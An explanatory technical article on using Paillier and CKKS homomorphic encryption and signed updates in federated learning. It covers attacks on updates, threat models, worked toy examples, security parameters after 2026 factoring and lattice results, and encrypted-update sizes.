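# Homomorphic encryption and signed updates in federated learning: what they protect and what they cost

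## What federated learning sends, and whom its participants may distrust

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting numbers to a central server, which averages them and returns the average for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's messages and photos are useful for training but too private to copy into a data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for "Hey Siri", and describes proposals to use it for hospital records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

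The updates that data owners send still contain information about the records used to compute them. Designers therefore often use homomorphic encryption, which lets the server sum updates it cannot read, and digital signatures, which let it check who sent them. How much these tools protect depends on what the participants send in each round and which of them cannot be trusted.

### One round of federated averaging

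For this purpose, a neural network is a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, so subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights improves the model a little.

At the start of round $t$ the server, or aggregator, picks some of the participants (the clients) and sends them the current global model $w_t$. Client $k$ makes one or more training passes over its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at weights of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends these back, or equivalently the change from $w_t$. Either one is its update. The aggregator then computes

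$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k,$$

an average in which a client with more data counts for more. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient and sends that. The difference matters below, because researchers have demonstrated many attacks only against FedSGD.

Take a model with just two weights, currently (0.50, −0.20), and three clients:

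| Client | Examples | Share of total | Weights after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (0.90, −0.10) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (0.60, −0.40) |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | (0.30, −0.20) |

The new first weight is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.45, and the new second weight is −0.01 − 0.12 − 0.12 = −0.25. A real model has thousands to billions of weights, and the aggregator does the same sum for each.

The aggregator does not need to see any one client's weights to do this calculation. If each client multiplies its weights by its own share before sending them, the aggregator only has to add the results, and every scheme for hiding updates relies on this.

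### What an update gives away

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and will generally contain much less. But they noted that if a model represents text by counting words, the gradient is non-zero only for words that occur, so it reveals exactly which words the user typed.

The general form of this attack is gradient inversion, which works backwards from an update to the training examples. One version needs only division when the network's first layer connects every input to every neuron. For a single example $x$, the gradient for a neuron's weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) is $c$, where $c$ measures how sensitive the loss is to that neuron. If the example is (0.2, 0.9) and $c = -0.5$, the weight gradients are (−0.10, −0.45) and the bias gradient is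 −0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the example exactly.

Clients normally train on batches, so the gradients of several examples are added together. But the usual kind of neuron, a ReLU, is inactive for many inputs and contributes nothing for them, so some neurons respond to only one example in the batch. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts with those neurons. It recovers the isolated examples, computes their contribution to the gradient and subtracts it, which isolates more examples. On ImageNet photographs, an aggregator that only observed recovered 99.7% of a batch of 64 and 94.7% of a batch of 128 from one gradient, but 17.5% of a batch of 256. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it recovered 48% of a batch of 64 and under 2% of a batch of 128. The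 network had only two layers and random starting weights, and the clients used FedSGD; the extension to FedAvg is future work.

In an older family of attacks, the attacker guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one the client sent. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in 2019. Later work, reviewed in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), extended gradient inversion to large batches, to text and to leaks that build up over several rounds. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested gradient matching on modern image classifiers of the kind people deploy, under conditions that favour the attacker, with one image per update and its label known. They recovered a partly recognisable picture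 from only one model, Swin-T. They conclude that such reconstruction is improbable in modern vision systems, but note that they did not give the attacker a generative model of what the client's data looks like.

These results are compatible because the division attack needs a fully connected first layer, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have not yet extended it to networks that begin with convolutions, as image models usually do. The risk therefore depends heavily on the architecture, and large vision models are the ones that resist. That offers little reassurance to a hospital with a small network and a table of patient records. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local weights might expose personal information through gradient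 inversion, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, and the division attack recovered whole batches of 64 from a tabular data set of smartphone motion measurements.

Membership inference is a more modest attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If everyone in the data has a certain disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to have lower loss and make more confident predictions on the records they were trained on than on other records.

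In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an exercise in which four clients trained models to predict the seed-coat colour of soybeans from gene variants. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to decide which client, if any, had trained on it, playing the role of an aggregator colluding with one client. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) combined seven simple classifiers with the model's loss and got 53% right, against about 26% for random assignment. The set-up favoured the attacker, who already knew the colluding client's records. There were also few records, each with 125,767 variants, and 100 training passes, which together encourage a model to memorise. Other attacks track a record over several rounds. *United We Defend* (2026) covers seven of these, some from the aggregator's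 position and some from a client's. One measures how steeply the model's loss on the record changes from round to round.

The soybean attack queried each client's model separately, which an aggregator can do whenever it receives updates in readable form. Hiding the individual updates prevents this, although the averaged model can also leak information.

### Institutions and devices

Federated learning has two settings, which use the same formula but differ in most other ways. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues put the typical number at 2 to 100. These clients are almost always online, have known identities, and can keep data and keys from one round to the next. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or sensors. There could in principle be up to ten billion of them, and the aggregator might select 50 to 5,000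 for a round. Each device will probably take part only once, over Wi-Fi or a slower connection, and 5% or more of those selected drop out before the round ends.

This difference affects nearly every cryptographic choice. Ten hospitals can exchange keys once, sign a contract and tolerate large messages, but phones may drop out before the second step of a protocol. Signatures are also awkward in the cross-device setting because, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the system does not address clients by identifiers at all. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging does not require knowing where an update came from, so clients could send theirs through an anonymity network such as Tor, but a client that signs every update with the same key gives up that anonymity.

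### Who might attack

The standard distinction is between semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") participants, who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, and malicious ones, who may do anything. The table draws on Avent and colleagues and on the earlier *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020).

| Adversary | What it sees | What it can do |
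|---|---|---|
| Network attacker | Traffic between clients and aggregator | Read, alter, replay or forge any message that lacks protection |
| Semi-honest aggregator | Everything clients send, in every round | Analyse it, while computing the average correctly |
| Malicious aggregator | The same | Also send doctored models to chosen clients, decide who takes part, leave updates out, return a false average |
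| Semi-honest client | The global model, in the rounds it joins | Analyse it, while training correctly |
| Malicious client | The same | Also send any update it likes, or lie about how much data it has |
| Coalition | Whatever its members see | Pool their messages and keys |

A network attacker who poses as the server to clients and as a client to the server can do roughly what a malicious aggregator can, and Enthoven and Al-Ars treat the two alike.

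A malicious participant can do much more harm than a semi-honest one. The passive attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 12% of the images in batches of 300 from ImageNet. When the aggregator first adjusted the biases in the model it sent out, so that more neurons would respond to only a few examples, it recovered 98%. A malicious client can exploit the averaging formula because it reports its own number of examples. If client A claimed 9,100 examples instead of 100, its update would have 91% of the weight in the average.

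Cryptography cannot stop colluding clients from combining the result with their own contributions to learn about the others'. Anyone who knows the result, 0.45, and the contributions of A and B, 0.09 and 0.18, can find C's by subtraction. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) adopts a definition under which a coalition may learn only what follows from the result and its members' own inputs. Two colluding clients out of three can learn everything this way, but a few out of a hundred learn much less.

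Morona-Mínguez and colleagues assume semi-honest clients. They argue that this is reasonable for groups of hospitals, because the hospitals know each other, have legal agreements and want the model to work. They regard the aggregator as the greater risk, since it can access what every client sends. For other deployments, there is no settled view of which adversary a designer should plan for. NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, which interviews winners of a UK–US prize challenge, warns that it is often very hard to know how real attackers will behave, and that a wrong guess can leave a deployed system under-defended. One of the winners, Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics, says it is easier to design a new federated architecture than to attack it thoroughly enough to trust it.

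### Five properties to keep apart

People who call a federated system "secure" may have any of five different properties in mind.

1. *Secrecy of each update*: nobody but the client learns its update, beyond what follows from the result and the attackers' own inputs.
2. *Secrecy of the global model*: nobody outside the group of clients, and in particular not the aggregator, learns the averaged weights.
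3. *Proof of origin*: whoever receives an update can check that a particular registered client sent it and that nobody has altered it since.
4. *Correctness of the sum*: clients can detect a result that differs from the true weighted sum of the updates they sent.
5. *Acceptability of each update*: the update meets some agreed standard for an honest contribution, so that it does not wreck or manipulate the model.

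Not every system needs all five. A company that trains a keyboard model on its customers' phones intends to own the result, so hiding the global model from the aggregator would defeat the purpose. Hospitals that train a model together do have a reason to hide it. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues observe that older definitions of private aggregation, which come from sensor networks, give the sum to the server, while in cross-silo learning the clients are the ones who need it.

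One security property does not guarantee another. A client can send a harmful update with a valid proof of origin, and an aggregator that cannot read any individual update can still add the updates up incorrectly.

### The cryptographic tools

In public-key encryption, each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching private key, which only its holder can use to decrypt it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a message of any length into a short digest of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 digest. To sign a message, the sender combines its digest with a private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. ECDSA, a widely used standard based on elliptic curves, works this way. Signing does not hide the message, so an update that must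 stay secret also has to be encrypted.

The main alternative to homomorphic encryption hides updates with random masks that cancel when the updates are added together. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If A and B share 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 3, the aggregator receives 7.09, −1.82 and −4.82 in place of 0.09, 0.18 and 0.18, and the total is still 0.45. Real protocols derive a fresh mask for every weight from a short shared secret, and need a recovery step for when clients drop out and leave masks uncancelled. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) points out that where only one client has a non-zero value, the sum is that client's value. Masking also lets the aggregator read the sum, whereas with homomorphic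 encryption it can pass the sum on without reading it.

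## Encrypting updates so that they can be added: Paillier and CKKS

An encryption scheme is additively homomorphic if anyone can combine two ciphertexts (encrypted messages) into an encryption of the messages' sum without holding the private key. Two widely used schemes have this property. Paillier, which Pascal Paillier published in 1999, adds integers exactly. CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, adds long vectors of real numbers and returns the sum with a small error.

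### Paillier with a toy key

Paillier uses modular arithmetic: a calculation modulo 35, for instance, keeps only the remainder after division by 35.

To generate Paillier keys, the key holder picks two large primes $p$ and $q$ of similar size and publishes their product $n = pq$. The private key consists of $\lambda$, the least common multiple of $p-1$ and $q-1$, and $\mu$, the number for which $\lambda\mu$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $n$. With $p = 5$ and $q = 7$, $n$ is 35 and $n^2$ is 1,225. The least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12, so $\lambda$ is 12, and $\mu$ is 3 because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 35 + 1.

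*Encryption.* To encrypt an integer $m$ from 0 to $n-1$, a client picks a random $r$ that has no factor in common with $n$ and computes

$$c = (1+n)^m \, r^n \bmod n^2.$$

The first factor encodes the message $m$. It equals $1 + mn$ modulo $n^2$, because every later term in the expansion of $(1+n)^m$ is a multiple of $n^2$. The second factor is a random mask.

In the earlier example, clients A and B contributed 0.09 and 0.18 to the first weight of the global model, or 9 and 18 in hundredths. Suppose A picks $r = 2$. Its mask is $2^{35}$ modulo 1,225, which is 18, so its ciphertext is (1 + 9 × 35) × 18 = 5,688, which reduces to 788. B picks $r = 3$, so its mask is 607 and its ciphertext is (1 + 18 × 35) × 607, which reduces to 817.

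*Addition.* The aggregator multiplies the ciphertexts 788 and 817 modulo $n^2$ and gets 671. Multiplying powers of $1+n$ adds their exponents, so the product contains $(1+n)^{27}$, and the two masks combine into one with $r = 6$.

*Decryption.* The key holder raises the ciphertext to the power $\lambda$. This turns the mask into 1, whatever $r$ was, and leaves $1 + m\lambda n$. Here $671^{12}$ reduces to 316. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 9, which is $m\lambda$ modulo 35. Multiplying by $\mu = 3$ gives 27, which represents the correct sum, 0.27.

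Raising a ciphertext to the power $k$ multiplies the hidden message by $k$, so the aggregator can also weight each client's update by a whole number of examples. The aggregator cannot multiply two encrypted numbers.

The scheme's security rests on the decisional composite residuosity assumption, which is that nobody can efficiently distinguish masks of the form $r^n$ from other numbers modulo $n^2$ without knowing the factors of $n$. Anyone who factors $n$ can compute $\lambda$ and decrypt everything. Nobody has proved that breaking Paillier is as hard as factoring, so an easier attack might exist, but none is known.

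### Turning weights into integers

Model weights are fractions and often negative, but Paillier can encrypt only integers from 0 to $n - 1$. The usual remedy is fixed-point encoding, in which all clients agree on a scale $S$, multiply each weight by it and round to the nearest integer. They represent a negative number $-a$ as $n - a$, and after decryption they read any result above $n/2$ as negative. Rounding changes each client's value by at most $1/(2S)$, so a sum over 100 clients is off by at most $50/S$, or about $10^{-8}$ when $S = 2^{32}$.

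The encoding fails when the true sum leaves the range from $-n/2$ to $n/2$. With the toy key, this happens as soon as client C joins. C adds 0.18 to the first weight, bringing its true total to 45 hundredths. The true total for the second weight is −25 hundredths. Both 45 and −25 leave remainder 10 modulo 35, so the clients would read both weights as 0.10 instead of 0.45 and −0.25, and decryption would not signal an error.

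With a real key, whose modulus has thousands of bits, a single weight will never overflow. But weights can overflow when designers pack many of them into one message to save space, because each then has only a narrow field. Adding 32-bit values from 100 clients requires seven spare bits per field. If the aggregator also multiplies the values by example counts that total a million, each field needs about 20 spare bits in total. If there are too few, the excess carries into the neighbouring weight and corrupts that too.

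### How CKKS encodes a vector

CKKS works on polynomials with $N$ coefficients, where the ring degree $N$ is a power of two. The coefficients are integers modulo a large integer $q$. In products, $x^N$ is replaced by −1, so the product of two polynomials never has more than $N$ coefficients. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues write this system as $\mathbb{Z}_q[x]/(1+x^N)$, but with a different letter.

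One polynomial can hold $N/2$ real numbers, in places called slots. The client finds the polynomial with real coefficients that has these numbers as its values at $N/2$ fixed points, which are complex numbers satisfying $x^N = -1$. It then multiplies the coefficients by a scale $\Delta$ and rounds them to integers. Adding two polynomials adds their values at every point, so it adds the two vectors slot by slot.

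With $N = 4$ there are two slots, and the vector $(u, v)$ becomes

$$\frac{u+v}{2} + \frac{u-v}{2\sqrt{2}}\,(x - x^3),$$

because $x - x^3$ equals $\sqrt{2}$ at the first point and $-\sqrt{2}$ at the second. The three clients of the running example have local weights (0.90, −0.10), (0.60, −0.40) and (0.30, −0.20). At a scale of 1,000 these become:

| Client | Encoded polynomial | Weight in the average |
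|---|---|---|
| A | 400 + 354(x − x³) | 1 |
| B | 100 + 354(x − x³) | 3 |
| C | 50 + 177(x − x³) | 6 |

Multiplying by the weights and adding gives 1,000 + 2,478(x − x³). A client decodes this by evaluating it at the two points and dividing by 10 × 1,000, which gives 0.4504 and −0.2504. The exact averages are 0.45 and −0.25, and the difference comes from rounding 353.55 to 354 and 176.78 to 177. At a scale of $2^{40}$, which is common in practice, the rounding error would be about a billion times smaller.

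### How CKKS encrypts it

The secret key is a polynomial $s$ with small coefficients, usually −1, 0 or 1. The public key is a pair: a random polynomial $a$, and $b = -as + e$, where $e$ is a small random error. To encrypt an encoded vector $m$, a client picks another small random polynomial $v$ and fresh errors $e_0$ and $e_1$, and sends two polynomials:

$$c_0 = vb + e_0 + m, \qquad c_1 = va + e_1.$$

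The key holder decrypts by computing $c_0 + c_1 s$. The large terms $-vas$ and $vas$ cancel, leaving $m + ve + e_0 + e_1 s$. The terms after $m$ are small and stay in the result as noise.

A client that knows $s$ can use a simpler form: it picks a fresh random $a$ and sends $(m + e - as,\ a)$. For example, this can be done with single numbers in place of polynomials, with $q = 10{,}000$, $s = 3$, and the constant coefficients of A and B above, 400 and 100. A picks $a = 4721$ and error 2, and sends (6239, 4721). B picks $a = 8156$ and error −1, and sends (5631, 8156). The aggregator adds each half separately, modulo 10,000, and gets (1870, 2877). Decryption gives 1870 + 3 × 2877 = 10,501, which wraps to 501. The true sum is 500, and the extra 1 is the sum of the two errors.

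Multiplying by a public client weight is almost as simple. If the weight is a whole number, the aggregator multiplies both polynomials by it, and the clients divide by the sum of the weights after decryption. If the weight is a fraction such as 0.3, the aggregator first multiplies it by a scale, say $2^{40}$, and rounds to an integer. The result then has scale $2^{80}$, so the aggregator divides the ciphertext by $2^{40}$ to bring the scale back to $2^{40}$. This step, called rescaling, shrinks the modulus $q$ by the same factor.

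The errors make the scheme secure, because without them anyone could work out $s$ from $a$ and $b$ by linear algebra. An attacker instead faces the ring learning with errors problem (Ring-LWE), which is to tell pairs such as $(a, -as+e)$ from pairs of random polynomials. Cryptographers study Ring-LWE as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and know no efficient way to solve it on an ordinary computer at the sizes in use.

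Evidence from small models suggests that the noise does little harm. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict cardiovascular disease from the records of 660,427 people in four Swedish counties, with each county as a client. Models trained on CKKS-encrypted updates performed about as well as models trained on the pooled data. However, the models were tiny: a logistic regression with 11 parameters and a neural network with 66.

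BFV is a lattice scheme that gives exact sums. It works on the same kind of polynomials as CKKS, but it encodes integers and keeps the noise separate from them, so decryption can round the noise away. It needs the same fixed-point encoding as Paillier and has the same risk of overflow. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues built one version of their aggregation protocol with BFV and another with CKKS. In earlier work on schemes where several parties share the decryption key, they had found that CKKS could match or beat BFV, contrary to what others had reported.

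### Ring degree, modulus and scale

A designer has to choose the scale, the modulus and the ring degree together. The scale sets the precision. The modulus has to be large enough to hold the scaled sum and any further growth from multiplication. For a given ring degree, a larger modulus makes Ring-LWE easier to solve, because the errors are smaller relative to the modulus. The ring degree therefore has to grow with the modulus to maintain security, which makes every polynomial longer.

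The Homomorphic Encryption Security Standard, which a group of researchers and companies drew up in 2018, sets limits for a security level of 128 bits, meaning that the best known attack would take about $2^{128}$ steps. For secret keys with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and attackers with ordinary computers, they are:

| Ring degree N | Slots | Largest modulus, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 54 |
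| 4,096 | 2,048 | 109 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 218 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 438 |
| 32,768 | 16,384 | 881 |

These figures are based on the estimated running times of attacks known in 2018. Better attacks can only reduce security, so anyone choosing parameters today should check the figures against current estimates and leave a margin.

Averaging fits near the top of the table. Suppose 1,000 clients each multiply their weights, which lie between −16 and 16, by their own shares and then encrypt the results at a scale of $2^{40}$. The modulus needs 40 bits for the scale, four for the size of the weights and one for the sign. Ten more would cover the sum even if the clients had not scaled their weights down, bringing the total to 55 bits, about half of what $N = 4{,}096$ allows. If the clients instead multiplied their weights by whole-number example counts adding up to a million, the sum would need 20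 extra bits rather than ten, for a total of 65, which also fits.

General encrypted computation is much more demanding than averaging because of its multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications that must happen in sequence. Each uses about 40 bits of modulus through rescaling. A calculation ten multiplications deep, with 60 bits left for the result, needs 460 bits, which is too many for $N = 16{,}384$, so $N$ must rise to 32,768. Deeper calculations, such as running a large neural network on encrypted inputs, eventually need bootstrapping, a slow procedure that restores a ciphertext's used-up modulus. Averaging has a depth of zero if the weights are whole numbers or the clients apply them first, and one if the aggregator multiplies by fractions.

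The Swedish study used a ring degree of 8,192, a scale of $2^{40}$ and a modulus in three parts of 60, 40 and 40 bits. The total of 140 bits is well within the 218-bit limit for that ring degree but above the 109-bit limit for a degree of 4,096. A system that only adds could have used the smaller ring.

Keeping the depth this low restricts what the aggregator can do. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sort clients into groups with similar data and train one model for each group. Sorting requires comparisons, which Paillier cannot do and CKKS can do only with a lot of computation, so the clients do the comparisons instead. The server sends out a description of each group, every client works out which one it resembles most, and the server only has to add up encrypted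 summaries of the members' data to update the descriptions. The method works with either scheme, but the server learns which group each client belongs to.

### What semantic security guarantees

Both schemes aim for semantic security under chosen-plaintext attack, which cryptographers define with a game. An attacker receives the public key and can encrypt any message. It then sends two messages of equal length to a challenger, who secretly picks one at random, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext. The attacker guesses which message it contains. A scheme is semantically secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

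The attacker chooses the messages, so the guarantee holds even against someone who has narrowed a client's update down to two candidates. A scheme that always encrypts a message in the same way cannot meet the definition, because the attacker could encrypt both candidates and compare the results with the client's ciphertext. Paillier uses $r$, and CKKS uses fresh errors, to make encryptions of the same message differ. In the toy example, B and C both encrypt 18, but if C picks $r = 4$, its ciphertext is 1,094, while B's is 817.

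In federated learning, the definition means that an aggregator without the private key learns nothing about the weights from the ciphertexts, no matter how many it collects or how it combines them, as long as the underlying assumption holds. It can still see who sent an update, when, and how many ciphertexts it took, which reveals the model's approximate size.

The guarantee covers only attackers who never see anything decrypted. It does not protect against a client that gives the aggregator the private key, or against inferences drawn from the decrypted average. With CKKS, decrypted results can also help an attacker recover the key, so who may see the results and who holds the key need to be considered together.

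### Anyone can alter a ciphertext

If the aggregator can add to a ciphertext, so can other people. Cryptographers call this malleability. In Paillier, multiplying a ciphertext by $1 + kn$ adds $k$ to the hidden message. Someone on the network who intercepts A's ciphertext, 788, can multiply it by 1 + 5 × 35 = 176 and pass on the result, which reduces to 263 and decrypts to 14 instead of 9. The attacker can do this without learning that the message was 9.

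In CKKS an attacker can add any encoded vector to $c_0$, which shifts chosen weights by chosen amounts. The attacker can also negate both polynomials, which flips the sign of every number in the ciphertext. If clients send changes to the model, as the Swedish ones did, the flip turns a step that lowers the loss into one that raises it. Or the attacker can discard the update and encrypt a new one, since anyone can use the public key. In each case the resulting ciphertext is valid and decrypts normally.

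No additively homomorphic scheme can meet a stronger definition of security, in which the attacker can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it is trying to read. The attacker could add 1 to the encrypted value, have the result decrypted, and subtract 1. Protection against tampering therefore has to come from other tools, starting with signatures.

### Paillier keys after the factoring of RSA-896

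The public modulus in Paillier, like that in RSA, the oldest widely used public-key system, is a product of two large secret primes, so progress in factoring threatens both systems. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, with help from the company's AI model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the previous record, an 862-bit number, was little more than two weeks old and that Weis had used idle graphics processors (GPUs). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the computation used existing factoring software that Claude had adapted, and took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

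A 1024-bit key is only 128 bits longer than an 896-bit key. The standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the best published factoring method for numbers of this size, suggests that factoring it would take about 30 times as much work. That is about 900 GPU-years, or most of a year on a thousand GPUs. The formula is rough and ignores the memory that the last stage requires, but governments and large companies could afford roughly that much computing. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor such keys.

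By the same formula, factoring a 2048-bit modulus would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Ivezic and Kovacs both describe 2048-bit keys as safe from ordinary computers.

Some papers on federated learning use Paillier with 1024-bit keys, a length that web certificates abandoned more than a decade ago, as McPherrin (2026) notes in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*. Matching the 128-bit security level assumed for CKKS above takes a modulus of about 3,072 bits. Encryption then involves three times as many multiplications, on numbers three times as long, and with ordinary methods each multiplication takes about nine times as long. A timing measured with a 1024-bit key therefore understates the computing time of a properly protected system by a factor of around 27, so comparing it with a timing for CKKS at the 128-bit level is unfair to CKKS.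 Past projects are also at risk, because anyone who stored encrypted updates sent under a 1024-bit key can decrypt them once they have enough computing power to factor it, and patients' medical histories stay sensitive for decades.

Official advice accepts the longer keys for now. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, observes that RSA is missing from the agency's list of algorithms to look out for, and that the advisory names 3,072-bit RSA as an acceptable stopgap. Given the DeepMind result, SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) goes too far in inferring that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Nothing public suggests a threat to 3,072 bits,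 but some of the relevant facts are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which. Paillier at 3,072 bits is a reasonable choice for a short-lived system, but a poor one for updates that must stay secret for decades.

### New attacks on the lattice problems behind CKKS

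CKKS does not depend on factoring, but the problem it does depend on, Ring-LWE, came under scrutiny in the same weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and related problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the lattice schemes NIST has standardised, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already far from feasible. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, but the group mentions separate recent work that makes such attacks slightly faster on structured lattices, the type CKKS uses.

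These reassurances concern the NIST schemes, and CKKS uses different parameters. The new algorithm's advantage grows with the ring degree. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the standardised schemes are unaffected because their degrees, between 256 and 1,024, are much smaller than the attack requires. CKKS typically uses degrees from 4,096 to 32,768. Ryan adds that the modulus, the size of the errors and the number of polynomials in the structure (the rank) all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. CKKS has a much larger modulus than the NIST schemes and the lowest possible rank.

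CKKS designers usually increase security by raising the degree, but according to the review group's analysis, this adds less protection against quantum attackers than cryptographers had believed. The two main NIST schemes instead keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank. None of this is an attack on CKKS, and an adversary would still need a large quantum computer.

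## How large encrypted updates become, and how to shrink them

A CKKS ciphertext is much larger than the weights it encrypts. Ciphertext expansion, the size of an encrypted update divided by its unencrypted size, depends mainly on the modulus and on how many slots the client fills. It can make training impractical on a slow connection. For example, one federated malware detector requires a 1.06 GB upload.

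### The size of a packed CKKS update

Each of a ciphertext's two polynomials has $N$ coefficients of $\log_2 q$ bits, and together they hold $N/2$ weights. An update with $P$ weights therefore takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{P}{N/2} \right\rceil \times 2N \log_2 q \ \text{ bits},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the client fills every slot, $N$ cancels and each weight takes $4\log_2 q$ bits. Compared with ordinary 32-bit weights, that is an expansion of $\log_2 q / 8$.

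A model with one million 32-bit weights takes up 4 MB unencrypted. A ciphertext with a ring degree of 8,192 and a 140-bit modulus, as in the Swedish heart study, holds 4,096 weights and takes up 287 KB. A ciphertext with a ring degree of 4,096 and a 60-bit modulus, which is enough for addition, holds 2,048 weights and takes up 61 KB.

| Arrangement | Ciphertexts | Total size | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
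| Packed, 140-bit modulus | 245 | 70 MB | about 17.5 |
| Packed, 60-bit modulus | 489 | 30 MB | about 7.5 |
| One weight per ciphertext, 140-bit modulus | 1,000,000 | 287 GB | about 72,000 |
| One weight per ciphertext, 60-bit modulus | 1,000,000 | 61 GB | about 15,000 |

The packed update shrinks only because the modulus is smaller. Halving the ring degree halves the length of each ciphertext, but the client then needs twice as many, so the total size stays the same.

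Empty slots take up as much space as full ones, so small models expand enormously when encrypted. The Swedish logistic regression had 11 parameters, which grew from 44 bytes to a 287 KB ciphertext. That hardly matters for one small message, but a large model with half-empty ciphertexts wastes a lot of bandwidth. In *FedML-HE*, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) encrypted a network of 1.7 million weights. The update took 103 MB with 4,096 slots per ciphertext, 205 MB with 2,048 and 407 MB with 1,024.

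The aggregator returns the average in encrypted form too, so clients usually download about as much as they upload.

### Measured sizes

NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* reports an early measurement from Clara Train 4.0, the company's medical imaging software. With a ring degree of 8,192 and a modulus of 60 + 40 + 40 bits, encryption increased the update for a network that outlines the spleen in CT scans from 19 MB to 283 MB, about 15 times its original size.

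The formula gives 17.5 times, and the difference probably comes from how the software stores ciphertexts. The modulus is a product of several primes, and each coefficient is a set of remainders, one for each prime. Clara Train used Microsoft SEAL, a library that reserves the last prime for operations on keys and leaves it out of the ciphertexts. The other primes total 100 bits, for an expansion of 12.5. But SEAL stores each remainder in a 64-bit word, which raises the expansion to 16. It then compresses the result, which is consistent with the measured 15 falling between 12.5 and 16.

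Jin and colleagues used a different library, PALISADE, and measured an expansion of about 16.6 for models ranging from small image classifiers to BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. BERT's encrypted update was 6.78 GB. For Llama 2, with 6.7 billion weights, the expansion was 31 and the encrypted update was 417 GB. The ratio nearly doubled because Llama's unencrypted weights take 16 bits each instead of 32, so an expansion figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the original weights.

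In NVIDIA's tests, encrypting the full model lengthened training by 16% to 20%. These figures don't include the time a hospital would spend sending 283 MB over its own connection, because the clients and the server ran on the same machine.

### How little precision is enough

A smaller modulus shrinks an update proportionally but leaves less room for precision. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon (2026) looked for the smallest modulus that works. Their aggregator multiplies each update by a fraction, so the modulus needs three primes: an inner prime equal to the scale, and two outer primes of equal size. The inner prime determines the precision after the decimal point, and the gap between the inner and outer primes leaves room for the digits before it.

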